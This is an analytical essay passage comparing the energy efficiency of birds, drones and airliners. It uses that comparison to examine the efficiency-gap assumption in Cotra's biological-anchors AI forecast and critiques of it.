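The entry also wrongly gives the flight's length as 26 days. The US Army article it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days, and lists 26 days as the previous record. Over 62 days, the Zephyr averaged about 900 km a day, close to the albatross's 950. The mistake doesn't affect the score of 111.7, because the calculation doesn't use the flight's duration, but it does affect any attempt to correct the score. If the aircraft used one full charge per night, 26 nights would give 4.3 kg·m/J, well ahead of the albatross, while 62 nights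 would give 1.8, about the same as the albatross. Over 62 nights, distance per unit of energy would be 24 m/kJ, a tenth of the albatross's and less than the 32 of The Spirit of Butt's Farm.

The figure of 1.8 is still rough. If the battery usually had charge left at dawn, the true score is higher. But 1.8 leaves out the electricity the motors used during the day. If they used as much by day as by night, the score falls to 0.9.

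The figures for electricity and fuel also include different losses. The 747's figure includes the energy lost in its engines, about two-thirds of what the fuel contains. The Zephyr's figure of 1.8 leaves out what is probably its largest loss, which occurs in the solar cells before the energy reaches the battery. The cells produce over 350 watts per square metre, whereas full sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360. Counting the sunlight needed for each night's charge would cut the Zephyr's figure to roughly 0.5, which is within the 747's range.

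### Birds and drones in still air

Some comparisons avoid the problem by studying flight in which neither the bird nor the aircraft takes energy from its surroundings. Chen and colleagues say one major reason birds travel so much further than drones is that birds use this energy. If so, the difference should shrink in still air.

Harvey and Inman collected published lift-to-drag ratios for birds in steady glides and for drones under 20 kg, leaving out helicopter-like and flapping drones. They excluded soaring because its results depend on the local wind and the bird's path. They also matched birds and drones by Reynolds number, which rises with a flyer's size and speed and affects how smoothly air flows over its wings.

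Contrary to their expectations, they found no definitive evidence that any gliding bird is more or less efficient than a comparable drone. Most of the drones had ratios between 3 and 14, but a volcano-monitoring drone reached 18 and a hand-launched glider 24. The best birds in wind tunnels, a swift and a jackdaw, reached about 13.

The result does not rule out a real difference in either direction. Wind tunnel tests give only a minimum for a bird's performance, and nobody has tested an albatross in one. Measurements of the same species can also differ by a factor of two. Pilots who followed black vultures in a sailplane estimated a ratio of about 23, but a vulture in a wind tunnel reached only about 12.

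Birds looked better at the smallest sizes and lowest speeds, but Harvey and Inman found only one drone to compare them with, the CICADA. This cheap, disposable glider has a lift-to-drag ratio of 3, well below those of the swift, the jackdaw and a small falcon. Its designers had to make it stack neatly in a container, so it is weak evidence of how well engineers could do at that size. The survey also covers only half of the steady-flight formula, because lift-to-drag ratio doesn't depend on how efficiently muscles or motors use energy.

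A bird's wings may be far from the best shape for saving energy. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, generated 506 possible wing outlines, discarded 75 that crossed over themselves, and scored the rest on four measures related to flight. They then compared these outlines with those of 1,139 real bird wings. The wings of albatrosses and other marine soarers were on average only 65 percent similar to the best outline for low-energy travel, which is longer and narrower than any living bird's. Hummingbird wings came within about 3 to 6 percent of the best outlines for hovering.

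Walters and colleagues suggest that albatross wings fall short of that outline because the birds have to land to nest, and longer wings would make landing and taking off harder. They also tested whether the need to manoeuvre could explain the shortfall, but marine soarers were no closer to the outline that best combines manoeuvrability with low drag.

The study used flat images of fully spread wings, scaled them all to the same length and ignored body mass, so a 65 percent similarity in outline does not mean that an albatross wastes 35 percent of its energy. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that the albatross is the best evolution could do if energy were all that mattered. In the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*, Walters says that for many birds "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight".

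### A checklist for a fair comparison

Before relying on an efficiency gap between an animal and a machine, one should check four things:

- Count the same energy for both. If wind and sunlight are free for one, they should be free for the other, and a joule of electricity is worth more than a joule of food or fuel.
- Choose flyers of similar size and speed. An albatross averages 12 metres per second and a 747 cruises at about 250, with tens of thousands of times the mass.
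- Give them the same task. A 747 can cross an ocean on a windless day, with passengers, while an albatross would probably sit on the water and wait.
- Use designs made for the metric, or allow for their other purposes, such as nesting or carrying a pilot.

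## Carrying the result from flight to the brain

Forecasters have used the gap between nature and engineering to estimate what AI will need. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It tried to predict when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. People call the method biological anchors because it starts from how much computation brains and evolution have done.

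### How a gap enters a forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts the brain's computing speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure, and multiplies it by ten to adjust for how sophisticated AI designs seemed in 2020. The result, 10^16, is the number of operations a transformative model would do per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

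The factor of ten then affects the cost of training, which Cotra estimates with this formula:

**training computation = F × H × K × P^α**

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second. The horizon *H* is roughly how many subjective seconds the model must run before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. *K* and α describe how the amount of training data grows with *P*.

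Cotra sets *P* at about a thirtieth of *F*, so multiplying *F* by ten also multiplies *P* by ten and raises the training computation by a factor of 10^(1+α). If α is between 0.5 and 1, a tenfold gap multiplies the training computation by 32 to 100, and a thousandfold gap multiplies it by about 30,000 to a million.

The gap matters less than the horizon, which Cotra considered the biggest uncertainty. The median estimate is 10^31 operations for a horizon of seconds to minutes and 10^38 for a horizon of hours to decades.

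Cotra also made an estimate from human learning. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this to a median of 10^27 and then to 10^28. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, one reason for thinking 10^27 was too low was that things people build are generally less efficient than things found in nature.

### Christiano's table

Some of the evidence for the gap came from a table by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reprints it. It compares engineered designs with natural ones in powers of ten, so "3 worse" means a thousand times worse:

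| Engineered design | Natural counterpart | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | 3 worse | Energy use |
| Artificial heart | Heart | 1–2 worse | Energy use |
| Solar panel | Plant | 1 better | Efficiency |
| Solar panel | Plant | 4 worse | Time to repay the energy of making it |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | 2 worse | Time to repay the energy of making it |
| V100 chip | Brain | 1–2 worse | Operations per joule |
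| V100 chip | Brain | 4 worse | Energy to manufacture |
| Light detector | Eye | 3–4 worse | Performance for a given power |
| Locomotion | Not specified | 2 worse | Energy use |

Flight does not have its own row. Christiano listed it among the things still to look at and compared only size, giving 40 millimetres across for the smallest drone and 0.15 millimetres for the smallest flying insect. Cotra's report, dated July 2020, also predates Fernandez's albatross page by four months.

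Christiano's estimates are rough. Christiano calculated that a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week, and guessed that kidneys use about 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5 percent of the body's mass. By these figures, the machine uses 340 times as much power. For computing, Christiano compared a V100 GPU doing 50 trillion operations per second on 300 watts with a brain doing 1,000 trillion on 20 watts. That makes the brain 300 times as efficient, but Christiano reduced the gap to a factor of between 10 and 100, partly because the V100 uses more precise arithmetic than a brain probably needs.

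Christiano concluded that engineered designs typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as natural ones for the same performance. Cotra's factor is only ten. Alexander's account suggests this is because Cotra also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power. For instance, a program that played the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive, though Alexander could not tell what "impressive" meant here.

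Like the flight ratio, the table measures something different from what it is meant to adjust. Cotra's factor is about how many operations a task needs, but the first V100 row measures the energy each operation takes, and the kidney and plant rows don't involve operations at all.

### The assumption that gaps are similar

To apply such a table to AI, one has to assume that the gap between nature and engineering is about the same in every field at a given date. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had called this argument crazy. In December 2025 Shah described what would make it more believable:

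- a fixed rule for choosing metrics, including a reason to compare the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, and not a brain's learning with a network's training;
- more examples and more precise estimates;
- the same comparison at earlier dates, such as 1950 and 2000;
- a theory of why the gaps should be similar.

Christiano's notes on each technology's history allow a crude version of the test at earlier dates, and the assumption does badly. Christiano estimated that computing became about ten times more efficient every five years from 2000. Solar panels took about half a century to become a hundred times cheaper. The C21 Project's figures for airliners imply that their mass-distance per energy only tripled between the 1930s and the 1980s. If these technologies had all been equally far behind nature in 2000, the gaps would differ widely now.

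Shah also sketched a possible theory. Evolution and engineers both search for good designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, the quality of what they find might depend mainly on how much they have searched, whatever the field.

Flight is a poor example for this theory. The 747's conversion efficiency is already about a third, so physics limits how much of the gap conversion efficiency can explain. The theory also applies only to qualities that evolution selected for and engineers tried to improve. Distance per unit of energy was only one of many qualities that shaped the butterfly and the airliner.

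Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in a December 2021 essay, which *Biological Anchors* quotes. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does. We can see the mistake because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we miss the same mistake in predictions based on computation only because we know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

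Yudkowsky gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing speed at 10^13 FLOP/s and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's method addresses this by including the computation needed for training, which Moravec left out.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that electrical power would be a reasonable yardstick if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if AI had begun to match insects when using about as much power as insects use, and if there were no better measure. Computation seemed to him to meet these conditions. AI performance has since kept improving fairly predictably with computation, which supports his main point. But we can't tell from this trend how much computation AI will need to match a brain.

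The estimates in Alexander's table span five orders of magnitude, and Alexander doubted that they would stay the same over time, since solar power had been far worse a few decades earlier. But nature usually seemed to outperform human technology by a few orders of magnitude at most, so Alexander argued that a forecaster could add that much uncertainty. This is a reasonable use of the table, but it supports a wide range of estimates and gives little reason to choose ten as the middle.

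### Does the brain's efficiency matter?

Kokotajlo, who tied the date of powered flight to engines' power-to-weight ratio, draws a different lesson from flight, that engineers could build planes without matching birds' efficiency or their ability to soar, flap or take off from rough ground.

The argument depends partly on why brains are efficient. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and make birth harder. Evolution would therefore favour a compact, intricate brain even if a large, simple one could think just as well. So we would expect brains to be efficient whether or not intelligence requires it.

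Kokotajlo also argues that abundant power makes a design problem easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, someone could have flown a crude craft with a rotor at each end. Kokotajlo thinks the Wright brothers' insights and experiments determined who flew first, but not which decade it happened in.

Kokotajlo also tries to make the best case that AI is far away because it can't learn from as little data as people can. He finds the argument good but not yet convincing. Someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight needed birds' energy efficiency, or that learning to control an aircraft would take decades.

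Like Cotra's factor of ten, this reading applies a lesson from other technologies to AI. Kokotajlo wanted a study of more cases, and thought that if flight turned out to be typical, it would be strong evidence that advanced AI was near.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks efficiency matters for a different question, how far and how fast AI could surpass people. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues that a young field of engineering starts far from the best possible designs, so engineers can improve one quality without giving up much of another. As the field matures, they run out of easy gains and face trade-offs. If the brain is already close to the best possible design, an AI that reached its level could not make itself vastly more efficient just by rewriting its software.

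Cannell's claim covers efficiency in general, including how many operations learning takes. The reply that an AI can use more electricity addresses only energy efficiency. Suppose that chips have stopped improving and that learning to think like a person takes at least 10^24 operations. An AI, however clever, would then need more hardware or more time to train a successor.

Showing that such a minimum exists is difficult. The figure of 10^24 matches Cotra's estimate for a brain's computation over 32 years, and Epoch AI notes that Google trained its PaLM language model, released in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24. PaLM did not match a person's abilities, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. This doesn't show whether better methods could succeed with less.

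Flight also shows that a limit on efficiency is not a limit on performance. A 747 is about as efficient as an albatross in still air, yet it flies twenty times as fast and carries hundreds of people.

### How the forecast turned out

Cotra's report gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2052. In February 2026 Alexander reviewed it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that date about twenty years too late. The review uses John Crox's comparison of the forecast's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation, which counts improvements in software as well as hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

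Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Her largest error was about software, which made training about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected an annual improvement of about 30 percent. She based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and had said it was the part of the model she had researched least.

These growth rates also show how much the efficiency gap matters to the date. The table below takes the increases in training cost calculated earlier and converts them into years of delay, assuming steady growth:

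| Assumed gap | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7–3.6 years | 1.5–1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 8–11 years | 4.4–5.8 years |

Replacing a tenfold gap with a thousandfold one would have moved Cotra's date by about five to seven years, a substantial change but much smaller than the error in the forecast. Alexander likewise found that the choice of anchors made little difference. Keeping only the anchor for a brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

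The review did not settle whether the method was sound. Alexander concedes that the anchors may have averaged out well by luck, and *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, made a more specific criticism, which Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's factor was supposed to describe AI algorithms as they were in 2020. But dialysis machines and solar panels have almost nothing to do with such algorithms, and using them would have produced a similar factor twenty years earlier or later.

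This seems right, and it is a serious problem. If software triples training efficiency each year, efficiency rises ninefold in two years, nearly as much as Cotra's whole adjustment. A comparison with kidneys can't reflect that change. The V100 row does depend on the date, but it tracks progress in chips rather than software.

Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, but the final adjustment in Cotra's report was one order of magnitude. The larger figure may come from the engineering examples alone, before Cotra weighed them against the comparisons with animals.

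### A day's work for a brain and a machine

One can also compare a brain and an AI system directly on a single task, without using kidneys or aeroplanes as analogies. Suppose an expert needs a working day to solve a problem that an AI system solves for $3.

A 20-watt brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an eight-hour day. The machine's energy use has to be inferred from its cost. If an H100-class chip rents for $2 an hour and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, then $3 pays for 1.5 hours and 1.5 kWh, about nine times what the brain uses. TokWatt's estimate for a task delegated to an AI agent is 0.15 kWh, about the same as the brain. Both figures for the machine are estimates rather than meter readings, and they exclude the energy used to train the model.

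The number of operations gives a different picture. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020 and that the price would halve every 2.5 years. On that trend, $3 bought about 1.7 × 10^18 operations in late 2026. These are the results for one problem that takes an expert eight hours:

| | Operations | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 | 0.16 |
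| AI system, at an assumed cost of $3 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.5 |
| Cotra's model, at 10^16 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^20 | – |

On these assumptions the machine would do about a seventeenth as many operations as the brain, but each operation would take about 160 times as much energy. The machine would need about a 170th of the operations that Cotra's figure implies.

This example can't refute Cotra's figure, because the $3 is assumed and Cotra's figure was for a model that could transform the economy, using the AI designs of 2020. The figure for the brain could also be a hundred times too high or too low, which is more than enough to reverse the result for operations.

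Including training makes the energy comparison depend on how much people use the model. If training took 100 million kWh and the model then did a billion such tasks, each task's share would be 0.1 kWh. With only a million tasks, it would be 100 kWh.

People need training too. A brain uses about 5,600 kWh in its first 32 years, which is 0.56 kWh per day when spread over a 10,000-day career. The brain also needs a body, and together they use about 100 watts. At that rate, an expert uses 0.8 kWh during a working day, and that day's share of the first 32 years adds 2.8 kWh. The total of 3.6 kWh is more than twice the machine's 1.5 kWh, which excludes training.
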